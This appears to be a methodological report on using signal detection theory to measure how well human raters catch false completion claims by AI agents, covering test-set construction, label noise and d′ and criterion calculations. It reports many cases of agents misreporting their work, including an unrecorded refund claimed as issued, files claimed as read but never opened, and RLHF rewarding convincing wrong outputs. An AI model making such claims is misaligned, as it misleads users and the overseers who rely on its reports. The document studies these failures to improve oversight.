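# Signal detection analysis of how human raters judge AI agents' completion claims

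## Agent completion claims and the people who rate them

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task on its own. It calls tools, reads the results, picks the next step, and ends by writing a message about what it has done. That message usually contains a completion claim, which is a statement that the agent has finished the task or a stated part of it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline's customer-service agent that told a customer it had updated the reservation and refunded $686 to the customer's card, though the database held no record of this.

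Developers pay people, called raters, to judge such reports, and use the judgements to train or evaluate the agent. A rater who reads the refund message can accept the claim or flag it as false. The message gives little help, since it would read the same if the money had moved.

In this report, a false completion claim is one that the state of the work or the agent's own records contradict, whatever the agent intended. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, likewise compare the final message with the transcript of what the agent did and infer nothing about motive. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent whose test runner crashed, which does not entitle it to write that the tests pass. If that agent reports that it ran the tests and they passed, its log contradicts the claim even if the code is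 correct. A false claim can also be a small part of a mostly true account. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) paraphrases a complaint from a user who found that an agent had failed to update one of 15 files while reporting otherwise.

Raters often have real evidence that supports the wrong conclusion. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one unfaithful claim in 37% of the 435 reports sampled. It describes an agent that merged some code changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to a shared repository and reported "Done". But the agent had pushed to the main repository, while the pull request (the proposal to merge the changes) followed one contributor's copy, so the work never reached the place where the user wanted it. A rater who checked only the tests would have had good grounds to accept the claim.

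Careful people therefore disagree about whether an agent succeeded. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had at least two annotators judge each of 106 runs in which an agent used websites. The annotators' agreement on whether the agent had succeeded was between 0.53 and 0.57 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

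Signal detection theory deals with verdicts like these, in which an observer must answer yes or no on uncertain evidence. Radar researchers did much of the early work, and by 1954 engineers had a full mathematical theory of detecting signals in noise. During the 1950s and 1960s, psychologists including Wilson Tanner, David Green and John Swets applied it to psychophysics (the measurement of how people perceive physical stimuli). They did so because the older methods could not separate how well a person perceived something from how willing that person was to report it.

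### The four outcomes

A claim is either true or false, and the rater either flags it or accepts it. Below, a false claim is the "signal" the rater is looking for.

| | Rater flags the claim | Rater accepts the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim is false** (signal present) | Hit: no refund went out, and the rater catches it | Miss: no refund went out, and the rater believes the agent |
| **Claim is true** (signal absent) | False alarm: the refund went out, and the rater calls the claim false | Correct rejection: the refund went out, and the rater believes the agent |

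The name "correct rejection" is awkward here, because the rater has accepted the agent's claim and rejected only the suggestion that it is false.

Two rates summarise the table. The hit rate is the share of false claims that the rater flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of true claims that the rater flags. The remaining false claims are misses and the remaining true claims are correct rejections, so separate rates for them would add no information.

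False alarms happen for understandable reasons. Yang and colleagues built an automatic checker for agents' reports, and in one case it flagged the claim that a standard installation command had created a particular file, because the agent had never gone back to look at the file. The file had been absent before, the command had succeeded, and the command normally creates that file. The human annotators accepted the claim, but a strict human rater could easily have flagged it too.

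Many authors treat success as the signal to detect, so their labels differ from those in the table above. Rosset and colleagues, and Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, use "false positive" to mean a bad output that the judge approved, which the table counts as a miss.

### Telling claims apart and being ready to doubt them

Suppose two raters each judge 200 claims, 100 false and 100 true. Both flag 80 of the false claims, but Rater A also flags 10 of the true ones, while Rater B flags 40. Someone who counted only the false claims caught would rate them equally good.

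Rater B catches 80 false claims by doubting a great many claims, which also leads Rater B to wrongly flag 40 others. A third person who flagged four in every five claims at random, without reading any, would also catch about 80 false ones.

Discrimination is how well a rater tells false claims from true ones, regardless of how readily the rater flags claims. Response bias is how much evidence the rater wants before flagging a claim; it doesn't imply prejudice, since every rater needs some threshold. Signal detection theory treats each claim as leaving the rater with some degree of doubt. False claims tend to raise more doubt than true ones, but the two overlap, and the rater flags any claim that raises more doubt than a personal limit. Lowering the limit makes the rater flag more claims of both kinds. To catch more false claims without also flagging more true ones, the rater has to reduce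 the overlap, for instance by checking the database.

In these terms, Rater B discriminates less well than Rater A and compensates with a lower limit for flagging claims. If Rater B became cautious enough to flag only 10 true claims, the number of false claims caught would fall to about 43 under the theory's usual assumptions. Rater A catches 80 while flagging the same number of true claims. Rater A could catch about 95 false claims without discriminating any better, by lowering the limit, but would then flag about 32 true ones.

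*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from 162 people who judged answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from science articles. About 70% of the answers were correct, and the researchers had planted the wrong ones. One group could open the whole article, another saw three relevant passages from it, and the third saw a language model's explanation of why the answer was right or wrong. The first two columns of figures below are the published group averages. The other two are approximate because they are calculated from those averages on the assumption that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong in every group.

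| What the person could consult | Answers accepted | Judgements correct | Wrong answers caught (derived) | Right answers rejected (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation by a language model | 86.5% | 80.8% | about 40% | about 2% |
| Whole article | 71.5% | 85.7% | about 74% | about 9% |
| Three passages | 64.7% | 83.1% | about 81% | about 16% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the people with passages caught about twice as many errors as the people with explanations and rejected far more correct answers. Both rates rise together down the table, which is roughly what one expects when raters' readiness to doubt changes but their ability to tell correct answers from errors does not. The raters judged facts in articles, not an agent's account of its own work, so the figures do not apply directly to completion claims.

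### How a rating becomes training

Developers can use a rating in training as a reward, a number assigned to one attempt by the agent. The reward is high if the rater accepted the agent's report and low if the rater flagged it. Training requires rewards for a very large number of attempts, and human rating is slow and expensive. Developers therefore often collect a limited set of ratings and train a second model, the reward model, to predict what a rater would decide. Wen and colleagues describe this as the usual arrangement in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

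The agent then attempts many tasks, many times. After each batch, the training algorithm adjusts the agent's parameters to make the actions and wording in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. Over many rounds, the agent comes to write the kind of report that raters like.

Unless the rater checks the airline's database, nobody in this loop does. With a miss, a false "refund issued" earns the same reward as a true one. A false alarm reduces the reward for an accurate report of completed work. The reward model learns both kinds of mistake and repeats them at scale. Yang and colleagues point to a related case in which the judge was a model. A system trained to simulate software environments began adding assurances of success to its output, which raised its scores without making the simulation more accurate.

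Researchers dispute how strongly this happens with human raters. Wen and colleagues reported that RLHF made wrong outputs more convincing. For example, people's acceptance of wrong programs rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the training code and found serious faults. In the reading-comprehension task, the reward model scored arguments about a story without having the story, and the model under training received such a short extract that about 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable from it. A model trained this way can hardly learn to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound right. When the critics repaired one of the settings and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the study with human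 judges, and they accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The mechanism is therefore credible, but the size of the effect in Wen and colleagues' experiment is a poor guide to its size in ordinary training.

### The appeal of a detection bonus

If agents earn reward for false completion claims that raters accept, an obvious remedy is a detection bonus, which is extra pay for each false claim a rater catches.

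Some evidence suggests that raters are too trusting. In the study by Irons and colleagues, people who read a machine-written explanation accepted 86.5% of answers when only about 70% were right. Rosset and colleagues had annotators judge the agent's runs unaided, then showed them an automatic verifier's verdict and reasoning. The annotators changed 16.6% of their judgements about success, nearly always from success to failure, after the verifier had pointed out a problem they had missed. These changes are weaker evidence of excessive trust than they appear, because the verifier rarely passed a run that an annotator had failed, which gave annotators little reason to change a failure to a success, and because some annotators may have deferred to the verifier.

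Confident wording probably influences human raters, though the clearest evidence comes from AI judges. Advani found that AI judges rated runs as more complete when the agent used words that suggested success, regardless of what had happened. In a further small test, rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style reversed roughly 20 to 25% of verdicts.

But raters sometimes accept false claims because they cannot tell that they are false, rather than because they are too trusting. Before any RLHF, the raters in Wen and colleagues' study accepted 41.0% and 46.7% of wrong answers in two versions of the reading task, where they had three minutes per question, and 29.6% of wrong programs, where they had ten minutes. Their error rates over all outputs were similar, at 42.9%, 40.8% and 31.3%, so they must have rejected correct outputs at broadly similar rates too. The comparison is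 approximate because the researchers calculated the acceptance figures on a subset of the questions. The raters mostly could not tell right outputs from wrong ones, at least in the time they had, even though they had a financial incentive to do so. A correct verdict on a reading question paid $3 and an incorrect one $1.50.

That scheme rewarded correct verdicts of both kinds, whereas a detection bonus rewards only hits. A rater can get more hits by checking claims more carefully or by flagging more of them. Careful checking, such as running the tests or searching for the refund, takes time and may require access that the rater lacks. Rater A and Rater B from the example above would earn the same detection bonus, as would the person flagging at random.

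The bonus may therefore make raters more suspicious when the developer wanted them to get better at telling true claims from false ones. The extra false alarms could then enter training and penalise agents for truthfully reporting that they finished. No published experiment appears to have tested such a bonus on people who rate agents' claims.

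## Building a test set of true and false completion claims

Measuring a rater's hit rate and false-alarm rate requires knowing which claims are false before the rater sees them. The raters can't supply this knowledge, because if their majority vote decides the truth, a mistake that most of them share counts as a correct answer.

The set also needs true claims, because raters can only raise false alarms on those. If a set had only 100 false claims, and a bonus for detecting them raised the number flagged from 60 to 85, researchers could not tell whether the raters had become more careful or only more suspicious.

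### Truth from the final state

Advani determined whether each completion claim was true by checking the state of the environment after the agent had finished. Most of the data came from tau2-bench, a public benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. A program compares the final state with the one the task requires. The program passed 8,146 of the 9,876 runs and failed 1,730.

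Advani then sorted the failed runs by searching their closing messages for certain phrases. A run counted as a false success if its message had wording such as "has been processed" but no admission of trouble (616 runs, 35.6% of failures). It counted as an honest failure if the message had wording such as "I cannot" but no claim of success (753 runs). The other 361 runs contained both kinds of phrase or neither. Human labels matched the phrase search on 91.5% of a sample of 200 sorted runs.

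False successes ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. They made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail, but 3% in telecoms, where the simulated customer could check the state independently. Telecoms had only 15 false successes and differs from airline and retail in other ways, so Advani offers the benefit of independent checking as a hypothesis.

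A second benchmark, AppWorld, needs no phrase search because its coding agents record "success" or "fail" in a database field when they stop. The agents work in simulated email, payment and shopping apps. Advani kept the two agent designs that sometimes recorded "fail". In the 1,879 failed runs where these agents recorded a status, they recorded "success" 1,425 times (75.8%).

A failed end state shows that something went wrong, but not which claim is false. An agent that issued a refund but did not change the seat fails the whole task, yet its claim about the refund is true. Advani's human check gives some reassurance, because it used the full run and confirmed 92 of 100 false successes. Anyone building a test set should still check each claimed action against the log.

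Someone also needs to read each passed run before it goes into the set as a true claim, because it may contain no completion claim. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined the original tau-bench, which includes deliberately impossible requests such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The right outcome for these requests is to leave the database unchanged, so an agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks.

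### Truth from the agent's transcript

Smyth and colleagues tested whether agents had done what they reported, without judging the quality of the work. Their benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five tasks in which an agent must review a collection of files. Three collections are code or configuration, one is a set of mathematical proofs, and one is a software team's backlog. The researchers ran twelve models 20 times on each task, but Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs. A program counted a file as opened if the agent had received at least one line found only in that file.

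Agents left at least one file unopened in 774 runs (67.9%). A language model then read each of these reports beside the list of opened and unopened files and sorted it:

- **Explicit overclaim** (409 runs, 52.8%): the report claims a complete review. In one run Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs and reported reading all 240.
- **Omission** (213 runs, 27.5%): the report claims no complete reading and doesn't mention the gap. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, though it had never opened 85 of them.
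- **Admission** (152 runs, 19.6%): the report discloses the gap. Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and named the largest group it had left unread.

Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of incomplete runs contained an overclaim or an omission, which the researchers call misleading. The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Overclaiming runs missed 58.2% of these defects, compared with 32.4% for runs that had opened every file. Runs that reported a gap missed even more (76.8%), but their users knew that the review was partial.

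To test the sorting, Smyth and colleagues had the same model judge every incomplete run eight times. All eight verdicts matched in 91.1% of runs, and where they differed, it was mostly between overclaim and omission. This shows that the judge is consistent, but not that it is right. A set of explicitly false statements depends on separating overclaims from omissions, so a person should read the runs where the verdicts were split between the two.

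A file counts as opened if the agent received even one line of it. This lenient test protects agents from unfair accusations, but it makes the runs that pass a poor source of true claims. Of the runs that opened every file, 17.8% read less than half the lines. In one run, GPT-5.6-sol reported that it had read all 240 proofs. It had opened all of them but received only 57% of the lines.

### Truth from claim-by-claim annotation

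Yang and colleagues worked with real sessions between developers and coding agents, where no program can determine the right answer. They sampled 500 sessions, took one report from each where they could, and kept the 435 that described work. One author compared the claims in each report with the earlier conversation and tool records, and another verified the labels. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37%), including 62 with exactly one and 57 with three or more.

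When the annotators could not settle a claim from the records, they left it unresolved but kept its report in the total, so fuller records might raise the 37%. This sample has no agreement figure because the second author checked the first author's labels instead of labelling independently.

The published agreement figure, a Cohen's kappa of 0.757, belongs to another part of the study. There the researchers collected 395 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. They set aside 56 because the records did not establish the state of the work, and two authors independently sorted the remaining 339 into eleven kinds. The eleven fall into four groups, and a claim can belong to more than one:

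| Group | Share of 339 claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | "All changes are in place", when some controls on the page still had the old input boxes |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | "All clean", when the saved output showed only that a check had run |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | A suspected cause of silent audio, reported as the established cause |
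| Evidence credited to the wrong thing | 8.3% | "Deployed and healthy", when the health check concerned an older version |

These shares describe errors that users noticed and agents conceded. Errors that nobody noticed may be of different kinds, and raters most need to catch those.

### Deciding what counts as false

The three studies' headline percentages can't be compared, because each has its own definition and its own denominator.

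| Study | Source of truth | What counts as false | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advani, tau2-bench | Final state | Claimed completion in a failed run | 35.6% of failed runs |
| Smyth and colleagues | Agent's transcript | Claimed to have read files it never opened | 52.8% of incomplete reviews |
| Yang and colleagues | Records, claim by claim | Any claim that the records contradict or do not support | 37.24% of reports |

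The definitions can also lead to different labels for the same case. In one of Yang and colleagues' sessions, an agent created four to-do files and reported that the number pending had gone from 6 to 14, when the true total was 10. The agent had saved the files to the repository, so a test for them would pass even though the report was false. Conversely, an agent can fail a task and truthfully report that it failed.

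Counting omissions as well as false statements can change whether a study finds that reporting improved or got worse. In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required agents to hand parts of the review to helper agents or forbade it. Among the reviews that remained incomplete, requiring helpers reduced explicit overclaims from 60.5% to 50.3%, but raised the share that were misleading through either overclaims or omissions from 80.7% to 93.8%.

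The main test set should exclude reports that mislead only by omission. The report about compiling 221 modules contains no false statement, so a rater who accepts it has answered correctly, even if a user would feel misled. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which measures deception between AI agents, makes the same distinction. Its scorer flags statements that the reference documents show to be false, and ignores omission, emphasis and unverifiable claims. A separate test should cover omissions and ask raters a different question, such as whether the report discloses everything the user needs to know.

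The builder needs to fix a rule for partly true reports in advance. One workable rule is to split the report into individual claims, highlight one, and ask the rater about that one alone. A claim is false if the evidence contradicts any part of it, true if the evidence supports all of it, and left out of the set otherwise. For example, if an agent updated 14 of 15 files, "I updated all 15 files" is false and "I updated 14 of the 15 files" is true. "I updated the files" is left out because it could mean either.

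This rule treats trivial and serious errors alike, so the builder should also record how serious each error is. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) calls a false completion claim "hard" when there is a concrete defect, such as a missing output, and "soft" when there is no evidence of one. About half of the false claims by one model, Sonnet, were soft. A rater who misses only soft claims does less damage than one who misses hard ones, but a single hit rate would not show the difference.

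Asking raters to judge whole reports is closer to how developers use ratings in training, but raters could then do fairly well by flagging the long reports. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being false, a report with two claims has about a 10% chance of containing a false one, and a report with ten claims has about a 40% chance.

### Matching true and false claims

The wording of a claim can also reveal whether it is true, or mislead raters. Advani asked five language models to judge whether agents had completed their tasks, using 295 tau2-bench runs and several prompts. Performance was measured by AUROC, here the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best result was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it could not see the agent's closing message. It scored 0.58 when the message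 was included. Even with the full task specification, the judges did not exceed 0.65.

Advani blames the judges' trust in confident closing language. Three of the judges gave runs with confident wording average suspicion scores 0.27 to 0.36 lower than runs that admitted failure. Some of that gap is sensible, since an agent's admission that it could not do the task is good evidence that it didn't. The rewriting test described earlier is better evidence of the wording's effect because it changed only the wording.

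Advani also reports that judges did poorly on AppWorld, with a best AUROC of 0.54, but that result is hard to interpret because the test compared false successes with honest failures. The agent had failed in both, so a perfect judge of completion would have given them all the same verdict and scored about 0.5.

On tau2-bench, simple classifiers that counted words and word pairs in only the closing messages did much better than the judges, reaching an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks absent from their training data. When Advani set each method to flag 10% of runs, the best classifier caught 72% of false successes and the best judge caught 13%, though half of the classifier's flags were wrong. The classifier also depended on domain-specific vocabulary, and its AUROC fell to about 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse. On AppWorld, a classifier that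 read only the sequence of software calls reached an AUROC of 0.95, again separating false successes from honest failures.

If a classifier can separate the true claims in a test set from the false ones by counting words, a rater can learn to do the same without checking any work. Advani's selection criteria may have created part of the difference between the two groups, since only false successes had to contain completion phrases, but not all of it, because a classifier that never saw the closing message did almost as well.

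True and false claims should be worded in the same style. Otherwise the false claims might sound confident and the true ones hesitant. A rater who simply distrusted confidence would then appear to discriminate well, and one who trusted it would appear to do worse than guessing. The builder can have one model rewrite all the reports, provided that someone then checks that the rewriting hasn't changed what any report claims.

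The best way to match true and false claims by task is to use two runs by the same agent on the same task, one ending in a true claim and the other in a false one. If the agent always succeeds or always fails at a task, the builder can alter the task. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) pairs each of 96 retail tasks that an agent cannot complete with a feasible counterpart. But if every false claim comes from an impossible task, raters can learn to recognise impossible tasks instead of false claims, so the test set also needs false claims about feasible tasks.

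After matching on task, length and wording, the builder can train a classifier on word counts from part of the set and test it on the rest. If it does better than chance, the text still contains clues to which claims are true. Matching also removes clues that raters could legitimately use in their ordinary work, where a hesitant closing message may be a sign of trouble. A smaller random sample of unmatched claims can show how the same raters perform on what they normally see.

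### Choosing how many claims are false

The natural base rate of false completion claims varies widely. *CURA* (2026) ran two agents on the same 361 computer tasks and found that 80.7% of one agent's completion claims were true, against 44.9% of the other's, so the base rates were about 19% and 55%. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), where agents write code to control a robot, GPT-6 Astra made 57 success claims, of which 3 were false (about 5%). Claude Opus 5 made 49 in one of its two set-ups, of which 13 were false (about 27%). Advani's tau2-bench runs give a base rate of about 7% if every successful run ended in a completion claim, and somewhat more if some did not.

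If false claims are rare in practice, a test set with the same base rate will contain too few of them to measure the hit rate precisely. With 200 claims and a base rate of 7%, only 14 are false. If a rater catches 80% of false claims in the long run, the hit rate measured on 14 items has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so it could easily come out at 70% or 90%. If 100 of the 200 claims are false, the standard error falls to 4 points. The other 100 claims still measure the false-alarm rate almost as well as 186 true claims would.

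An even split of true and false claims is efficient, but it may change how raters behave, because how much evidence they should require before flagging a claim depends on how common false claims are. The builder should publish the base rate and tell every group of raters the same thing about it. If one group expects half the claims to be false and another expects a tenth, a difference in their flags may come from those expectations rather than the pay scheme being tested.

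### Deciding what raters can see

The test differs depending on what evidence raters can see. If an agent claims to have issued a refund, a rater who sees only the report can use its wording and plausibility. A rater who also has the log can look for the refund call, and one who can open the database can look for the refund itself.

*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) offers weak evidence on how well raters judge from reports alone. Agents were told how to work, for example to open files one at a time. Nine raters without access to the logs judged 29 matched pairs of sessions. By majority vote, they recognised none of the 15 sessions in which the agent had complied, and they agreed with each other only slightly (kappa = 0.13). An automatic check of the logs was right at least 95% of the time.

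The count of 0 out of 15 does not establish Shin's conclusion that no reader could reliably recover the agent's behaviour from the text. With three categories to choose from, random choices would have been right about a third of the time, so a score of zero suggests that the raters leaned away from the correct answer. The count covers only the compliant sessions, so it can't separate poor discrimination from general suspicion. The study is also small and has a single author, and Advani's classifiers show that closing messages can carry some information about what happened.

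The builder should fix what evidence raters can access and how much time they have, and report results separately for each arrangement. The builder should also check that the evidence can settle each claim. For example, if a payment service received a refund request and later rejected it, but the log shows only that the request was received, a careful rater who reads the log will still get the item wrong.

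### Hiding the test items

Raters who recognise a test item may check it more carefully than their ordinary work, so test items should appear in the normal queue and format, with no unusual file names or dates. Raters can know that some items are tests, as long as they don't know which ones. No rater should see both halves of a matched pair, since the contrast could reveal the answer. The builder should retire items once raters have had time to discuss them.

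Mixing test items into the queue also limits how much they change the base rate of false claims. If 5% of the queue consists of test items, half of them false, and 7% of the ordinary claims are false, the rate across the whole queue is about 9%. Raters then work under nearly normal conditions, while the test items still supply equal numbers of true and false claims. This method is slow, because a rater must judge 4,000 claims to complete 200 test items.

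### How wrong labels distort the results

Any labeling method will produce some wrong labels. Zhu and colleagues cite an analysis of SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, in which agents passed the tests without a correct fix on 5.2% of tasks. *ReIn* (2026) had to filter out noisy annotations before reusing tau-bench.

Take Rater A from the earlier example, who flags 80% of false claims and 10% of true ones, and suppose that 10% of the labels in each half of the set are wrong. Assume also that the rater responds to what each claim really is. The items labelled false are then 90% false and 10% true, and the reverse holds for the items labelled true:

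- measured hit rate = 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 10% = 73%
- measured false-alarm rate = 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 80% = 17%

If 10% of the labels in each class are wrong, even a perfect rater will appear to miss 10% of false claims and wrongly flag 10% of true ones. These errors also lower d′, the standard measure of discrimination, where 0 means guessing and higher is better. Rater A's d′ falls from 2.12 to 1.57. Rater B, who flags 80% of false claims and 40% of true ones, falls from 1.09 to 0.86. Both raters look worse than they are, and the gap between them shrinks by about a third, which makes a real improvement in judgement harder to detect.

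Labelling errors distort the measured hit rate more when false claims are rare. In a set of 1,000 claims with 70 false, a 2% labelling error rate means that about 19 of the roughly 87 claims labelled false are actually true. Rater A's measured hit rate then drops from 80% to about 65%.

Wrong labels can also inflate a rater's score. Suppose a broken program passes weak tests, so the claim that it is complete is labeled true. A rater who relies on the same tests accepts the claim and is scored as correct, while a more careful rater who finds the fault is scored as making a false alarm. So when a good rater disagrees with a label, the builder should recheck the item before scoring it.

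Independent review can find many of these errors. For *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 agent runs, two reviewers from the research team checked every run and its labels, and a third resolved their disagreements. They changed only 5 of the safe/unsafe labels, but 165 of the finer labels for the risk, the failure and the harm. Labels for the type of false claim may need similar review.

Reviewers should report raw agreement alongside kappa, because when nearly all items belong to one category, kappa can be low even if reviewers usually agree. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, annotators agreed on the severity of 36 out of 40 false claims, but kappa was 0.29. Because 38 of the 40 claims were in the "hard" category, the agreement expected by chance was 86%.

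## Calculating discrimination and response bias from raters' answers

Researchers use a rater's answers on a labelled test set to calculate a hit rate, H, and a false-alarm rate, F. They convert these rates into d′, which measures discrimination, and the criterion c, which measures response bias.

### From two rates to two measures

The usual version of signal detection theory assumes that the doubt raised by true claims follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), and that the doubt raised by false claims follows another with the same standard deviation but a higher mean. The distance between the two means, measured in standard deviations, is d′. The rater flags a claim when their doubt exceeds a threshold, k, on the same scale.

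Nobody can observe doubt directly, but the two rates show where the limit must lie. The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(p) is the point with a share p of the curve below it. For example, z(0.50) = 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.10) is about −1.28. If a rater flags 10% of true claims, the limit must be 1.28 units above the average true claim, because 10% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. In general, k = −z(F). The same reasoning applied to the false claims gives z(H) = d′ − k, and together the two equations give

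- d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The criterion c is the distance from the midpoint between the peaks to the rater's limit. When c is 0, the share of false claims the rater misses equals the share of true claims the rater wrongly flags. When c is positive, the rater requires more evidence before flagging a claim, so the share of misses is larger than the share of wrong flags. A negative c means the reverse. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models deciding when to act, uses the same formulas and also treats a positive c as conservative. The sign needs checking in each study, because Witt, Taylor and colleagues, in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, print c without the factor of −1/2, which reverses the sign and doubles the size.

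A d′ of 0 means that the rater flags true and false claims equally often. If half the claims are false and c is 0, a d′ of 1 corresponds to 69% correct verdicts, a d′ of 2 to 84%, and a d′ of 3 to 93%. A negative d′ means that the rater flags true claims more often than false ones. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found negative d′ values when language models judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Laubrock points out that bias can't explain a negative d′, because it shifts the verdicts on both kinds of text in the same direction.

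Here is an invented example. Before a detection bonus, a group of raters flags 60% of false claims and 10% of true ones:

- d′ = 0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.53
- c = −(0.25 − 1.28) / 2 = 0.51

After the bonus, they flag 80% of false claims and 24.4% of true ones:

- d′ = 0.84 − (−0.69) = 1.53
- c = −(0.84 − 0.69) / 2 = −0.07

The raters catch a third more false claims, but they are no better at telling true claims from false ones. They have only lowered their threshold for flagging a claim, from 1.28 to 0.69. If the bonus had instead made them check the work more carefully, they might have flagged 80% of false claims and still only 10% of true ones, which would have raised d′ to 2.12.

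In that better outcome c also falls, from 0.51 to 0.22, although the raters flag no more true claims than before. The limit has not moved, but the peaks are further apart, so the midpoint between them is closer to the limit. A lower c alongside a higher d′ is therefore not a sign that raters have started to doubt true claims, so a study should report F alongside c.

Some researchers report β instead of c. β is the height of the false-claim curve at the rater's limit divided by the height of the true-claim curve there, which equals e raised to the power d′ × c. In the example, β falls from 2.2 to 0.9. Before the bonus, the raters flagged a claim only if their level of doubt about it was at least 2.2 times as common among false claims as among true ones. Afterwards, they also flagged some claims whose level of doubt was slightly more common among true claims. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study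 of how an AI model assesses damaged buildings, lists β among its checks that do not assume equal bell curves, but its formula for β does assume them.

### Why simpler scores mislead

The table applies the invented rates to 1,000 claims, of which 200 are false. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and Youden's J is H − F.

| | Before the bonus | After: more suspicion | After: better checking |
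|---|---|---|---|
| False claims caught | 120 | 160 | 160 |
| True claims flagged | 80 | about 195 | 80 |
| Accuracy | 84% | about 76% | 88% |
| Precision | 60% | 45% | 67% |
| Youden's J | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| d′ | 1.53 | 1.53 | 2.12 |
| c | 0.51 | −0.07 | 0.22 |

The catch rate is the same in the last two columns, so a developer who evaluated the bonus by catch rate would conclude in both cases that it had worked.

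Real catch rates can be just as misleading. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets in which people received AI advice on matters ranging from skin cancer to fake news. When the advice contradicted people's own judgement, they rejected it 80% of the time if it was wrong and 66% of the time if it was right. The 80% alone would make them look more vigilant than they were.

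Coding agents that test other programs show the same problem. In *SpecGuardBench* (2026), the share of tasks on which GPT-5.6-sol detected faulty programs was eight percentage points higher than GLM-5.3's, and so was the share on which it raised false alarms. DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected faulty programs on as many tasks as Claude Opus 5, but its share of tasks with false alarms was six points higher. A ranking that ignored false alarms would place GPT-5.6-sol well above GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro level with Claude Opus 5.

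A catch rate is more informative when catching an error requires the person to locate it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people worked with agents on 71 tasks that each contained a hidden defect. They resolved 27.8% of the defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second. These figures don't include a false-alarm rate, which is needed to calculate d′. Still, doubting every claim would not have repaired a defect such as a faulty refund rule, so some of the gain probably came from better checking.

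The invented raters' accuracy falls when they become more suspicious only because most of the claims are true. If half of the claims were false, the same change would raise accuracy from 75% to about 78%. Accuracy would stay the same if about 42% of the claims were false. *FearCaut-Qwen* notes that on a test with many dangerous cases, readiness to call danger can raise accuracy even if discrimination stays the same or gets worse. A test set split evenly between true and false claims is the efficient choice for measuring both rates, but it would make the suspicious raters look more accurate even though they would make more mistakes in their ordinary work.

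Precision has the opposite weakness, because raters can increase it by flagging very few claims. If the invented raters kept their d′ of 1.53 but flagged only 2% of true claims, they would catch 30% of false ones. Their precision would rise from 60% to 79%, but the number of false claims they caught would fall from 120 to about 60. Precision also depends on the base rate. If 50 of the 1,000 claims were false instead of 200, the raters' original hit and false-alarm rates would give a precision of only 24%.

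Youden's J comes closest to d′, because it takes both rates into account and does not depend on the base rate. But J is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, and under the bell-curve model this difference changes with the rater's limit even when d′ stays the same. Lowering the limit slightly raises J if the rater is cautious, because it adds more percentage points of hits than of false alarms, and lowers J if the rater already flags freely. With d′ fixed at 1.53, J is 0.50 before the bonus, reaches its maximum of 0.56 where c is 0, and drops to 0.41 if the raters go on to flag 95% of false claims and 54% of true ones. J is also useful for describing how much an agent can learn from a flag, but a small rise in J does not prove that the raters' judgement has improved.

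### ROC curves and confidence ratings

An ROC curve plots H against F for every limit a rater could adopt. Under the bell-curve model, H equals the share of a standard bell curve below d′ + z(F). Raters with a d′ of 1.53 could therefore have 30% hits with 2% false alarms, 60% with 10%, 80% with 24% or 95% with 54%. Raters move along this curve when they become more or less suspicious, and move to a higher curve when their discrimination improves.

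Yes-or-no verdicts give one point on the curve. Researchers can get several points without changing anyone's pay by asking raters how confident they are. The invented counts below are for 100 false and 100 true claims. Each row gives the rates that would result if the raters flagged every claim that received that row's answer or any answer above it.

| Rater's answer | False claims | True claims | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
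|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly false | 30 | 2 | 30% | 2% |
| Probably false | 30 | 8 | 60% | 10% |
| Unsure | 20 | 14 | 80% | 24% |
| Probably true | 15 | 30 | 95% | 54% |
| Certainly true | 5 | 46 | 100% | 100% |

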